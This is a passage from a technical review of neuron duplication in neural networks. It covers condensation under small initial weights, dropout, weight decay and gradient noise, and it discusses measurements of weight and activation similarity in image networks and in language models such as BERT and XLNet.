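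To look for the same effect in real data, they trained a network with one convolutional layer of 120 filters, each 3 × 3, on 6,000 MNIST images. They scaled the filters to equal length and used k-means to sort them into four clusters. Most filters were at a fairly small angle to their cluster's centre, and the angles were clearly smaller than for 120 random filters sorted the same way.

They also used the four centres as the filters of a small network and trained only its last layer and the biases of its first layer. Across a range of training set sizes, this network performed nearly as well as the 120-filter network and better than four-filter networks trained from random weights. Four filters therefore captured most of what the 120 had learned. However, filters with only nine weights can't vary much, so the result may not hold in deeper layers, where filters have hundreds or thousands of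 weights.

### Condensation from small initial weights

This kind of clustering also occurs outside XOR. Xu and colleagues use the term condensation for the general tendency of neurons in a layer to form groups with similar outputs during training. Their explanation starts from the symmetry that swapping two neurons in a layer does not change the network. The same equation of motion therefore describes how every neuron in the layer changes during training. If that equation has only a few stable directions and the layer has many neurons, many of the neurons must end up in the same directions.

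The equation is simplest when the initial weights are very small. Consider a layer of tanh neurons with one output and a squared-error loss. While the weights are tiny, the output is almost zero, so the error on each example is roughly the target with its sign reversed, whatever the individual neurons do. Since tanh(z) is close to z near zero, a neuron with incoming weights w and outgoing weight a then changes at the rates

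dw/dt = a g  and  da/dt = g·w

where g is the average over the training examples of the target times the input. The vector g is the same for every neuron. The part of w that lies along g grows in proportion to a, and a grows in proportion to that part, so both grow exponentially. The part of w at right angles to g does not change.

Suppose a neuron starts with an outgoing weight of 0.001 and an incoming weight vector with components of 0.001 along g and 0.003 perpendicular to it. The vector is 72° away from g. When the outgoing weight and the component along g have grown a hundredfold, to 0.1, the perpendicular component is still 0.003, so the angle is less than 2°. If a neuron's outgoing weight is sufficiently negative, its incoming weight vector turns towards −g instead, which makes the neuron a sign-flipped copy.

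If all the weights had started a hundred times larger, the neuron would already have had a weight of 0.1 along g, but also 0.3 across it, so it would still have been 72° away from g. The approximation fails once the output is no longer small compared with the targets. Small initial weights therefore give the neurons more time to align before the network begins to fit the data, which favours condensation but also slows training.

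The number of initial directions depends on the activation function σ(z). Xu and colleagues describe this dependence using a number p, the lowest power of z in σ(z) near zero. The value of p is 1 for tanh(z), which behaves like z near zero, and 2 for z·tanh(z), which behaves like z². In experiments, neurons first gathered around at most 2p directions, which is one opposite pair for tanh(z) and two for z·tanh(z). Theoretical analysis supports this bound when p is 1 and, for any p, when the network has a single input.

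ReLU has no derivative at zero, so it needs a separate analysis, which gives a similar result. As the initial weights and the learning rate approach zero, the neurons of a two-layer ReLU network align with a discrete set of directions before the loss falls.

### The phase diagram

How small the initial weights need to be depends on the width of the network. Xu and colleagues describe a phase diagram with two exponents, γ and γ′, for networks with one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons, as m goes to infinity. Each neuron's initial contribution to the output is proportional to m^(−γ), and the ratio of the initial outgoing weights to the incoming ones is proportional to m^(−γ′).

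If γ is less than 1, or γ′ is greater than γ − 1, the incoming weights change very little during training relative to their initial size. This is called the linear regime because the output is nearly a linear function of the changes in the weights. If γ is greater than 1 and γ′ is less than γ − 1, the relative change grows without limit as the network gets wider.

| Standard deviation of initial incoming weights | Standard deviation of initial outgoing weights | γ | γ′ | Regime |
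|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/√m | ½ | ½ | linear |
| 1/√m | 1/√m | 1 | 0 | on the boundary |
| 1/m² | 1/m² | 4 | 0 | condensed |

When γ is small, the neurons' initial contributions are large, so tiny changes in all the neurons are together enough to fit the data. When γ′ is large, the outgoing weights start so small that the incoming weights receive almost no gradient, and the network fits the data mainly by changing its outgoing weights.

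The first row of the table matches common default settings for a network with a fixed number of inputs, so the theory does not predict condensation for very wide two-layer networks with ordinary initial weights. The theorems also describe only how far the weights move. Experiments show that the neurons gather into groups whenever the weights move far, but the theorems do not establish this.

### How the number of groups grows

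One or two directions are rarely enough to fit a data set. In one of Xu and colleagues' experiments, a network with 100 ReLU neurons learned a function made up of four ReLU pieces. Its initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.0001. The neurons first gathered around a few directions, and the number of directions then increased as the loss fell. Some neurons never moved because they were inactive on every training example and so received no gradient.

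This fits the embedding principle, under which a wide network with few groups can stay near a critical point of a narrower one until some of its duplicate neurons become different. It also means the number of duplicates depends on when training stops. A network that has just begun to fit its data may have far fewer distinct neurons than at the end of training.

Simple tasks can leave a network with very few groups. Xu and colleagues trained a network with one convolutional layer of 32 tanh filters on MNIST, starting from very small weights. When the network reached 100% accuracy on the training images, the filters' weights tended towards two opposite directions. The filters' outputs formed even clearer groups than their weights did. The network still classified 97.62% of the test images correctly.

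Most proofs of condensation concern the start of training in networks with one or two hidden layers and small initial weights. Condensation does not always help. Xu and colleagues cite an example in which early alignment later prevents a network from fitting its data well. They call condensation "a tendency or bias" that training settings can strengthen or suppress, and do not expect every network to become extremely condensed. They also found that its strength varies between the layers of a trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network.

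### Dropout

Dropout is a training method that turns off a random selection of neurons at each step and scales up the rest to compensate. *Internal node bagging* (2018) gives an early argument that dropout produces copies of neurons, describing it as training a group of neurons for each feature and then sampling from the group. Xu and colleagues give a similar intuition that the output can stay correct whichever neurons are off only if the remaining neurons do much the same work as those they replace.

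Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, made the argument precise for networks with one output, a squared-error loss and dropout in the last hidden layer. Let cⱼ(xᵢ) be neuron j's contribution to the output on example i, meaning its activation times its outgoing weight. If dropout keeps each neuron with probability p and there are n examples, the average loss under dropout equals the ordinary loss plus the penalty

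(1 − p)/(2np) · Σᵢ Σⱼ cⱼ(xᵢ)²

The penalty arises because dropout makes the output random. A neuron contributes c/p with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is still c, but its variance is c²(1 − p)/p. This variance adds to the average squared error.

The effect is clearest with two neurons that must together output 2 on one example and 4 on another.

| Contributions of neuron A | Contributions of neuron B | Sum of squares |
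|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | (0, 0) | 20 |
| (2, 1) | (0, 3) | 14 |
| (0.5, 1) | (1.5, 3) | 12.5 |
| (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 10 |

All four rows fit the data, but the equal split has the lowest penalty of any solution. If both are ReLU neurons with one input and a bias, and both are active on the two examples, equal contributions also require incoming weights that point in the same direction, so the neurons are copies.

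Zhang and Xu extended this to networks of any width with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and a single input. Each neuron's output has a kink where the neuron switches on. Suppose the network fits the data perfectly, but two neurons that switch on in the same direction have kinks at different places between the same two neighbouring data points, away from the ends of the data. Zhang and Xu proved that an arbitrarily small change to the weights can then reduce the penalty while preserving the perfect fit. At a minimum of the penalty, the two kinks must therefore coincide, so the neurons are copies of each other up to scale. The network in the proof also has a linear term in its output. With only one training example, neurons do not condense even under dropout.

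The effect does not depend on small initial weights. Zhang and Xu trained networks with 1,000 tanh neurons per hidden layer from weights in the linear regime. The weights stayed close to their initial values without dropout, but with it the neurons with non-zero weights gathered around several directions. In another experiment, they trained without dropout for 200,000 steps, until the loss was low, and then either switched dropout on or added the penalty directly to the loss. The neurons gathered in both cases, which is good evidence that the penalty causes the grouping. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, dropout also reduced the number of distinct filter directions, where filters with a cosine similarity above 0.95 counted as having the same direction.

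Other evidence on dropout is mixed. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022) reports that dropout significantly increased redundancy in the hidden layers of networks trained on simple logic tasks. *An ETF view of Dropout regularization* (2018) refers to the view that dropout makes features less correlated, which is the opposite of copying. It adds that the link between dropout and methods that directly reduce correlation is not fully established, and that the two sometimes work against each other.

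A network can spread a computation evenly across neurons without making them copies of each other. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018) showed in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* that, in networks with one hidden layer and no activation function, dropout tends to give all hidden neurons weight vectors of the same length. These vectors can still point in different directions.

### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at each step, which under plain gradient descent has the same effect as a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. For ReLU neurons, this penalty limits the number of directions but not the number of neurons. One neuron with an outgoing weight of 2 and incoming weights of length 2 has a penalty of 2² + 2² = 8. Two copies with outgoing weights of √2 and incoming weights of length √2 make the same combined contribution and have the same total penalty. But if neurons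 with different directions are all active on the same examples, a single direction can give the same total output on those examples with a smaller penalty.

This argument describes which solutions are cheapest, not whether gradient descent finds them. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, studied the path that training takes from large initial weights. Their main experiment fitted four data points with 200 ReLU neurons and went through three stages:

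- **Fitting.** The loss fell to its lowest value within about 450 steps, while the neurons' directions remained widely spread.
- **Compression.** Until about step 16,000, weight decay shrank the neurons' contributions. Their directions began to narrow.
- **Condensation.** The contributions then stayed almost constant, while the neurons' directions converged into tight groups by step 80,000.

Weight decay aligns neurons only indirectly, through the training error, because shrinking a weight vector does not change its direction. The penalty keeps the network from fitting its targets exactly, and the small error that remains continues to produce a gradient. As the weights shrink, this error grows, and the gradient turns the neurons more strongly. All neurons receive gradients from the same error, and with n training examples and one input variable, they can converge to at most 4n directions.

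Without weight decay, the same network fitted the data quickly and its neurons did not condense. Starting from small weights without decay also produced two main groups, but the fit took longer and some neurons with small contributions remained scattered. With decay, every neuron active on at least one example joined a group.

Xu, Lin and colleagues proved that the angles within a group shrink exponentially, but only under strong assumptions. The neurons must already be close to a stable direction, that direction must move slowly, and each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights must be equal in size. They also did not prove that the groups match the pieces of the function being learned. In experiments with other functions, the neurons formed more groups than the functions had pieces.

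### Noise in the gradients

Networks usually train by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. Identical neurons stay identical under this method too. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) argue in *Stochastic Collapse* that the noise from random batches can also make different neurons more similar.

The effect arises because the noise in the difference between two neurons shrinks as the difference shrinks. Suppose that each batch multiplies a small difference by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so the average gradient pushes the neurons apart. But one step of each kind multiplies the difference by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so after 50 steps of each kind only about 0.5% of it is left. With enough noise, neurons can therefore become copies even where separating them would reduce the loss. *Symmetry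 Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (2023) also derives a tendency towards identical neurons from the fact that swapping two neurons doesn't change the loss.

Chen and colleagues gave a mathematical condition under which noise attracts the weights to such a state. For identical neurons, though, they support the claim with a two-neuron example and experiments on larger networks. They trained two image networks, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes), with a smooth activation function in place of ReLU. In several layers, hierarchical clustering found large groups of neurons with nearly identical incoming weights. The outgoing weights fell into the same groups, although the clustering did not use them.

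Higher learning rates, which amplify the noise, generally left fewer independent neurons, as did longer training at a high rate. The count excluded both copies and neurons with very small weights, so these trends do not reflect copying alone. Smaller batches should also add noise, but the effect of batch size was less clear.

Noise alone does not produce copies of neurons in every training setup. Zhang and Xu found no significant condensation when they trained a two-layer tanh network without dropout on batches of two examples. They used a learning rate of 0.001, whereas Chen and colleagues used 0.1 in some experiments, which may explain the difference in results.

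### Transformers and standard initial weights

The mathematics of condensation is less developed for transformers. Chen and Luo (2025), in *From Condensation to Rank Collapse*, analysed a one-layer transformer with very small initial weights on two-class tasks. Attention combines information from different words. Its query and key matrices determine how much each word contributes, and its value matrix determines what information the word passes on. The weight vectors in the value matrix align first, while the query and key matrices barely change. The proof assumes that certain weights already agree in sign and direction. In an experiment, nearly all of these weights met that condition within 200 steps.

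Chen and Luo observed the same order of events in a two-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia text. They left out layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales the hidden state, so their model differed from those in practical use.

Weight decay can have a similar effect. Xu, Lin and colleagues trained two small transformers, starting from identical weights, to apply pairs of simple arithmetic operations. With a strong weight decay of 0.8, the rows of the query and key matrices aligned, and the model was much more accurate on two pairs of operations it had not seen in training. Without weight decay, the rows did not align this way. As with the hidden state, the individual rows depend partly on an arbitrary choice of axes, because rotating the queries and keys together does not change the attention.

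The most direct evidence on language models comes from *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (Hang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which compares models trained from a standard initial weight scale with models trained from a smaller one. The models have up to 1.5 billion parameters, or up to 3 billion if they use only some of their parameters for each word. For a matrix with 2,048 inputs, the initial weights have a standard deviation of about 0.022 at the standard scale and 0.0005 at the smaller one.

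With smaller initial weights, the rows of the examined matrices soon aligned into a few blocks, and the matrices' stable rank, a measure of how many directions their rows effectively span, dropped steeply. Models with standard initial weights had no such phase. Their rows showed only diffuse similarities from the start, and the stable rank declined slowly. Training a large transformer therefore does not automatically produce early condensation. Even in the models with small initial weights, the blocks weakened and the stable rank rose again later in training, so rows that are similar early on may not stay similar.

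## Measurements of weight similarity in trained networks

Much of the evidence on condensation comes from small tasks or from networks with very small initial weights. To measure how common copies are in more typical networks, researchers compare neurons' weight vectors after training. In *Reducing Duplicate Filters in Deep Neural Networks*, RoyChowdhury, Sharma and Learned-Miller (2017) did this for networks of several widths trained on CIFAR-10.

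### Groups of near-duplicates

Their fully connected networks had a first hidden layer of 100, 500 or 1,000 neurons and a second of 100. Each first-layer neuron had 3,072 incoming weights, one for each colour value in a 32 × 32 image. The researchers computed the cosine similarity of every pair of first-layer neurons and linked the pairs whose similarity exceeded a threshold. All neurons connected by a path of links formed one group, and a neuron without links was a group of its own.

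At a cosine similarity threshold of 0.9, the layers of 100, 500 and 1,000 neurons had 91, 277 and 356 groups respectively. If one neuron per group is enough, 9%, 45% and 64% of the neurons were surplus. Chance can't explain these groups, because the cosine similarity of two random vectors with 3,072 entries is almost always within 0.1 of zero.

Not all the extra neurons in the wider layers were copies. RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe many of them as subtly different from those in the narrower layers, as if one detector for brown had been split into detectors for auburn and chestnut. The wider layers also had more neurons with very small weights, which may be surplus even if they don't resemble other neurons.

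Grouping neurons by linking them in chains can exaggerate duplication. Suppose four weight vectors lie in a plane at angles of 0°, 25°, 50° and 75°. Neighbouring vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.91, so a threshold of 0.9 puts all four in one group, although the first and last have a similarity of only 0.26. When the researchers displayed the weights as images, neurons grouped at a threshold of 0.95 looked virtually identical, but some groups at 0.8 contained neurons that looked quite different. If every pair of neurons in a group had to have a similarity above 0.9, the widest layer would have at least 356 groups, and possibly many more.

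The convolutional networks had 100, 500 or 1,000 filters in the first layer and 50 in the second. Near-duplicates were uncommon in the first layer and absent from later ones, and extra width made much less difference. RoyChowdhury and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks develop fewer copies because they have fewer parameters and are less prone to overfitting, but did not test this explanation.

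### Similarity during training

RoyChowdhury and colleagues also followed the first layer of a 500-neuron network through training. Its weight vectors started nearly perpendicular to one another. Between batches 190 and 270, the loss fell sharply for the first time and large blocks of neurons became similar. By batch 620 the neurons had become more distinct again, and only part of the grouping remained at batch 2,760.

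This sequence resembles condensation, in that the neurons group together early and then spread out. The copies in the trained network may therefore be left over from the early grouping. However, the evidence is a series of similarity maps from one training run, with no count of the groups at each stage.

Stronger weight decay also seemed to produce more copies. As weight decay increased from 0.001 to 0.018 in the 100-neuron network, the filters became smoother and a green patch appeared in many of them. The researchers judged these changes by eye, and accuracy on the training images fell from 81% to 55% over the same range.

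### Merging the groups

If the neurons in a group are copies, merging them should do little harm. Weight vectors in the same group often had very different lengths, so RoyChowdhury and colleagues first divided each neuron's incoming weight vector by its length and multiplied the neuron's outgoing weights by that length. They then replaced each group with one neuron that had the group's average incoming weights, average bias and summed outgoing weights.

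For comparison, the same number of neurons, those with the smallest weights, were deleted from the original network. In the fully connected networks, merging reduced test accuracy less than deletion did. In the convolutional networks, deletion worked as well as merging or better, because strict similarity thresholds left almost nothing to merge, while looser ones led to merging filters that were too different, which reduced accuracy.

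The result for fully connected networks supports the view that many grouped neurons were near-copies. But merging also has a built-in advantage over deletion, because adding up the outgoing weights compensates for the neurons removed. The experiment does not separate this advantage from the benefit of choosing similar neurons.

### Deeper convolutional networks

RoyChowdhury and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and found few near-copies among its filters. In the third and fourth of its five convolutional layers, even a threshold of 0.3 left most filters unmerged.

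Other convolutional networks have many more filters that are similar to each other. Ayinde, Inanc and Zurada (2019), in *On Correlation of Features Extracted by Deep Neural Networks*, used hierarchical clustering, joining two clusters only if the average cosine similarity between their filters exceeded a threshold. This makes it less likely that a chain of similar pairs will link dissimilar filters into one cluster. They kept one filter from each cluster, counted the rest as redundant, and averaged the results over all layers of four VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10.

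| Network | Convolutional layers | Redundant at threshold 0.5 | Redundant at threshold 0.7 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 8 | 24.1% | 12.8% | 92.09% |
| VGG-13 | 10 | 26.9% | 12.9% | 93.65% |
| VGG-16 | 13 | 52.6% | 37.2% | 93.51% |
| VGG-19 | 16 | 68.3% | 60.3% | 93.24% |

At a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7, the share of redundant filters was nearly five times as large in the deepest network as in the shallowest, and the deepest network was slightly more accurate. A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46°, so many of these filters may be similar without being copies. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of the weight vectors, so the count may include filters whose weights are too small to matter.

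Ayinde and colleagues found a similar effect of depth in fully connected networks trained on MNIST. With one hidden layer of 100 neurons, no pair of neurons had a similarity above 0.4, but with four such layers many pairs reached 0.9. The number of redundant neurons also rose almost in proportion to width. Networks with ReLU or tanh activations had fewer redundant neurons than networks with sigmoid activations, which map every number to between 0 and 1.

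Similar filters may be concentrated in the last layers. Xu and colleagues plotted heatmaps of the cosine similarity between every pair of filters in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. Filters in the last convolutional layer formed clear groups, both by their weights and by their outputs on 512 images, while those in the first showed little grouping by either measure. The heatmaps do not show how many filters are copies, but they do show that studying only first-layer filters could miss most of the similarity in a network.

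Yvinec, Cord and colleagues (2021), in *RED*, found the same pattern across layers using a different measure. Trained networks had no filters with exactly equal weights, but the weights in each layer clustered around certain values, so the researchers rounded each weight to one of these values. In a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10, merging the filters that rounding made identical removed 58% of the network's parameters, with the largest reductions in the last layers. Rounding produced almost no identical filters at the start of training, but many after ten passes through the data.

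Rounding barely affected the network's decisions. It changed the outputs by 0.75 on average, while the highest output exceeded the second highest by an average of 10.43. But rounding can make different filters identical. For example, if zero is one of the values around which a layer's weights cluster, all filters with only very small weights may round to the same vector. The 58% therefore doesn't estimate how much of the network consisted of copies before rounding.

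Extra width generally increased this kind of redundancy in Yvinec and colleagues' 28-layer networks. Merging filters that were identical after rounding removed 11% of the parameters at twice the standard width and 26% at ten times the standard width. Duplication can therefore also grow with width in networks that are not fully connected.

### Opposite filters and repeated shapes

Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, paired each AlexNet filter with the filter in the same layer that had the lowest cosine similarity to it. In the first layer, many pairs were nearly opposite, with light areas in one filter where the other had dark ones. Random filters had no near-opposites. The pattern weakened in deeper layers.

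Shang and colleagues attribute the pairs of neurons with opposite weights to ReLU. Since a ReLU neuron is inactive wherever its opposite is active, the network needs both neurons to detect a pattern and its reverse. A search that ignores the sign of the cosine would wrongly count them as copies.

The redundancy here is in the stored weights, because the network learns the same pattern twice. To avoid this, Shang and colleagues introduced concatenated ReLU, which gives each filter two outputs, ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z), where z is its weighted sum. On CIFAR-10, using concatenated ReLU with half as many filters halved the number of parameters and reduced the error rate from 9.17% to 8.37%. In a network trained on ImageNet with concatenated ReLU in its first four layers, the opposite pairs disappeared from those layers.

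In another ImageNet network, later layers weighted a filter's two outputs differently. The average correlation between the two sets of outgoing weights was only 0.13 to 0.46, depending on the layer, which is further evidence that opposite filters have different functions.

Filters can also have the same shape without being interchangeable. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (Kiasari, 2025) describes eight typical shapes found by clustering the filters of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. A reduced version of the network was almost as accurate with only eight mathematically defined filters as with filters learned from scratch. But these are depthwise filters, each of which processes a different input channel. As Yvinec and colleagues point out, two such filters cannot perform identical operations even if their weights match, so they cannot be merged as copies.

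### Language models

Few studies directly compare the weights of neurons within the same layer of a large language model. Recent work mostly compares one layer with another. *DOCS* (Min and Wang, 2025) takes each neuron in one layer and finds its highest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, to any neuron in a second layer. It then summarises these maxima in a score between 0 and 1.

Neighbouring layers generally had higher similarity scores than distant ones in the models tested, which included versions of Llama and Gemma. In one 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, layers 7 to 12 formed a cluster. Models' weights were also similar before and after training to follow instructions, with scores above 0.7 for every weight matrix examined.

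These scores do not measure duplication within a layer. A layer compared with itself always scores 1, whether or not it contains duplicate neurons, because every neuron matches itself perfectly. Similarity between layers also does not mean that neurons can be merged, since neurons in different layers receive different inputs. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) makes an even coarser comparison, between long vectors formed from each layer's weight matrices.

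The clearest evidence of weight similarity within layers comes from experiments on initial weights. Xu and colleagues trained small transformers on combinations of arithmetic operations and found that the rows of a query matrix grouped more strongly when training started from smaller weights. Hang and colleagues trained larger language models from standard initial weights and found only diffuse similarities among the rows. Neither result is a reason to assume that an ordinary language model contains as many near-copies as the widest fully connected layer studied by RoyChowdhury and colleagues.

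### The disagreement over dropout

Zhang and Xu found that dropout makes neurons gather into groups, but RoyChowdhury and colleagues found slightly fewer duplicates with dropout than without it. Their counts of groups at a threshold of 0.9 were as follows, where the dropout rate is the share of neurons turned off at each step and more groups mean fewer duplicates:

| Neurons in first layer | No dropout | Rate 0.2 | Rate 0.5 | Rate 0.8 |
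|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | 95 | 95 | 97 |
| 500 | 277 | 272 | 290 | 285 |
| 1,000 | 356 | 365 | 368 | 384 |

The differences are small, and the 500-neuron layer had more duplicates at a dropout rate of 0.2 than without dropout. RoyChowdhury and colleagues do not report how much these counts vary between training runs. The table is therefore better evidence that duplicates survive dropout than that dropout reduces their number. Still, it does not show the strong grouping that Zhang and Xu observed.

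Differences between the networks could explain this. Zhang and Xu's main networks did not form groups without dropout, so any grouping was easy to notice, whereas RoyChowdhury and colleagues' wider layers already had many groups. Zhang and Xu's theory also does not cover the results in the table, because they come from the first of two hidden layers in a network with ten outputs.

The two studies also counted neurons differently. For their ResNet-18 experiment, Zhang and Xu counted the smallest number of directions needed for every filter to have a cosine similarity above 0.95 with at least one of them, so a long chain of filters cannot be counted as a single direction. If training moves the four vectors in the earlier example from 0°, 25°, 50° and 75° to 0°, 0°, 75° and 75°, the layer ends up with two pairs of exact copies. With a threshold of 0.9, however, the number of linked groups rises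 from one to two, which looks like a loss of duplicates. Zhang and Xu's method gives two directions both before and after at the same threshold.

Yvinec and colleagues got results closer to Zhang and Xu's. When they added dropout to the last layer of a ResNet-56, merging filters that were identical after rounding removed considerably more parameters on average, though the amount varied widely over ten runs. The difference was smaller when they also merged filters that were only similar, which suggests that dropout may have turned some similar filters into closer copies without greatly increasing overall similarity.

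Dropout can also make identical neurons diverge. *Beyond Signal Propagation* (2020) notes that when neurons start with identical weights, dropout may turn off one while another receives an update. This random separation could work against the penalty that favours equal contributions, leaving the neurons similar but not identical, in which case the similarity threshold determines whether they count as duplicates.

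Measures that do not rely on weights mostly associate dropout with redundancy, as in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that dropout reduced the effective number of features by up to 50% in small networks trained on parity tasks. It proposes that this happens because each feature occupies more neurons, leaving room for fewer features, but the lower number alone does not establish this.

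These findings can be consistent with RoyChowdhury and colleagues' counts, because the dropout penalty acts on neurons' contributions to the output rather than directly on their incoming weights. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so dropout could make neurons' activations more alike without raising the similarity of their weights above 0.9.

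## Measurements of activation similarity in trained networks

Researchers find neurons that behave alike despite having different weights by recording activations over many inputs and correlating them. The correlations depend on the inputs as well as the neurons, so the same network can have many correlated neurons on one data set and few on another.

### Why weights and activations can disagree

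For two neurons' weighted sums, before the activation function, the dependence on the inputs has a simple formula. If the incoming weights are w₁ and w₂, the Pearson correlation is

r = w₁ᵀCw₂ / √(w₁ᵀCw₁ · w₂ᵀCw₂)

where C is the covariance matrix of the inputs, which lists how much each input varies and how closely each pair varies together. If the inputs are uncorrelated and all vary equally, C cancels out and r is the cosine similarity of the weights.

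Correlated inputs can make neurons with very different weights respond similarly. Suppose a layer has 100 inputs with equal variance and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. One neuron adds up the first 50 inputs and another adds up the last 50. Their weight vectors are perpendicular, but their weighted sums correlate at 0.98, because the component the inputs share accumulates in both sums while the rest largely averages out.

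Neurons with identical incoming weights can also have different activations if their biases differ. For example, two ReLU neurons might have the same weighted sum before the bias, following a standard normal distribution across inputs. If the first has a bias of 0 and the second a bias of −2, the first is active on half of the inputs and the second on about 2%, and their activations correlate at only 0.44. Comparing their weights without their biases would lead to counting them as copies.

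Two ReLU neurons with opposite weights and no biases, like the pairs Shang and colleagues found in AlexNet, are never active together, yet their activations on the same inputs have a correlation of −0.47. A moderate correlation, positive or negative, is therefore poor evidence that one neuron can replace another.

### Neurons in separately trained image networks

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks with nearly the same architecture as AlexNet on ImageNet, starting from different random weights. All four reached an accuracy of about 59%. The researchers then correlated the activations of neurons in the same layer over the ImageNet validation images, both within a network and between networks.

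Each neuron in one network was matched with the most highly correlated neuron in another. The share of neurons with no match above a correlation of 0.5 was 17% in the first convolutional layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth.

Some matches between neurons in two networks became much worse when each neuron could be used only once. Li and colleagues suggest that this happens because the networks use different numbers of neurons for the same kind of pattern. If one network has six neurons for faces and the other has five, the sixth has to be paired with an almost unrelated neuron.

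They looked for such groups by pooling the neurons of two networks and clustering them by correlation. One cluster contained four neurons from the first network and three from the second that all responded to green objects. Another contained three neurons from each network that responded to red and magenta objects.

The procedure produced 43, 113, 130, 155 and 131 clusters in the five convolutional layers, which have 192, 512, 768, 768 and 512 neurons across the two networks. The researchers chose the initial number of clusters and then split the largest ones, so these totals are not counts of distinct neurons. In an example from the second layer, a correlation above 0.2 was enough to link two neurons. The clusters are early evidence that several neurons in a layer can respond to similar patterns, but they do not show how many neurons are copies.

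### Correlated dimensions in BERT and XLNet

A larger study of language models, *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (Fahim Dalvi and colleagues, 2020), examined the base versions of BERT and XLNet, two early transformers. Both models represent each word by a hidden state of 768 numbers, which 12 successive layers update. The initial representation and the 12 layer outputs together have 13 × 768 = 9,984 dimensions, which the study calls neurons.

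The researchers recorded the activation of every dimension on about 44,000 tokens (words and punctuation marks) from the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated text. They defined the distance between two dimensions as 1 − |r|, where r is their correlation, so perfectly correlated dimensions are at distance 0 and uncorrelated ones at distance 1. They then applied hierarchical clustering with average linkage, which joins two clusters if the average distance between their members is below a threshold. They kept one dimension at random from each cluster.

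To find out how much information was lost, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the remaining dimensions and compared them, on 11 tasks, with classifiers trained on all 9,984. Four tasks required a label for each word, such as its part of speech. The other seven concerned sentences or pairs of sentences, such as whether a film review is positive. For these seven, the researchers first trained the language model itself on the task.

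The averages over all 11 tasks were as follows:

| Distance threshold | Equivalent absolute correlation | BERT dimensions removed | BERT accuracy | XLNet dimensions removed | XLNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no clustering | – | 0% | 88.3% | 0% | 87.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 19% | 88.3% | 15% | 88.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 51% | 88.3% | 48% | 88.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 72% | 88.2% | 69% | 88.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 85% | 88.2% | 85% | 88.5% |
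| 0.8 | 0.2 | 89% | 86.7% | 89% | 87.3% |

Dalvi and colleagues concluded that 85% of BERT's dimensions and 92% of XLNet's could be removed at a threshold of 0.7 without reducing average accuracy. However, the BERT figure is an average over all 11 tasks, while the XLNet figure covers only the four word-labelling tasks. The two models hardly differ when compared on the same tasks, with about 85% of each model's dimensions removable over all 11 tasks and about 92% over the four word-labelling tasks.

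They also examined which layers the clusters came from, using a stricter threshold of 0.3. About 95% of clusters contained only dimensions from the same layer or adjacent layers. They took this as a reason to compress models by narrowing layers rather than removing them.

### What the 85% figure measures

A distance of 0.7 corresponds to an absolute correlation of 0.3, so one dimension accounts for 0.3² = 9% of the variance of the other. Most of the removed dimensions were therefore not copies of the ones kept. The opposite ReLU neurons described above, with a correlation of −0.47, would also count as redundant at this threshold. Dalvi and colleagues describe the threshold as the maximum distance between any two members of a cluster, but average linkage limits only the average distance, so some members can be further apart than 0.7.

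The results at a threshold of 0.1 are a better guide to near-copies, since the average absolute correlation there must be at least 0.9. At that threshold, the removable share falls to 19% for BERT and 15% for XLNet. This share also varies between tasks and models. On part-of-speech labelling, it is 31% for BERT and 10% for XLNet.

Even these near-copies may be the same dimension in successive layers rather than duplicates within a layer. A transformer layer adds its output to the hidden state it receives, so each dimension keeps much of its previous value. If the added part is independent of the old value and has a quarter of its variance, the old and new values correlate at 0.89, even if no two dimensions in the same layer are alike.

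Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, recorded the 4,096 hidden-state dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 32 layers, at two points in every layer. The correlation between a dimension's values at successive points was already above 0.8 in the earliest layers and increased in later ones.

The same effect could explain much of the redundancy in BERT and XLNet. On the word-labelling tasks, clustering at a threshold of 0.7 left 789 to 795 dimensions in BERT and 824 to 833 in XLNet. At 0.8, it left 748 to 764 in BERT and 762 to 775 in XLNet. All these numbers are close to 768, the width of a single layer, as expected if most clusters contained the same dimension from all 13 stages. Keeping one stage out of 13 removes 92% of the dimensions. Dalvi and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is correct, their result is not a reason to make the layers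 narrower.

The experiment also does not show that any dimension could be pruned from the language model. The full model still computed every activation, and the researchers only withheld some of them from the classifiers. Each classifier then learned new weights for the dimensions it received, so it could use information that the model itself does not use.

Accuracy can stay the same even if the removed dimensions contained a great deal of information that the others lack, because the remaining dimensions only need to preserve what the 11 tasks require. A task can require very little. When Dalvi and colleagues selected dimensions for each task separately, ten were enough to recognise duplicate questions with 90.8% accuracy, compared with 91.2% for all 9,984. *Few Dimensions are Enough* (2025) reports that two well-chosen dimensions of BERT performed about as well as all of them on all but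 two of the tasks tested.

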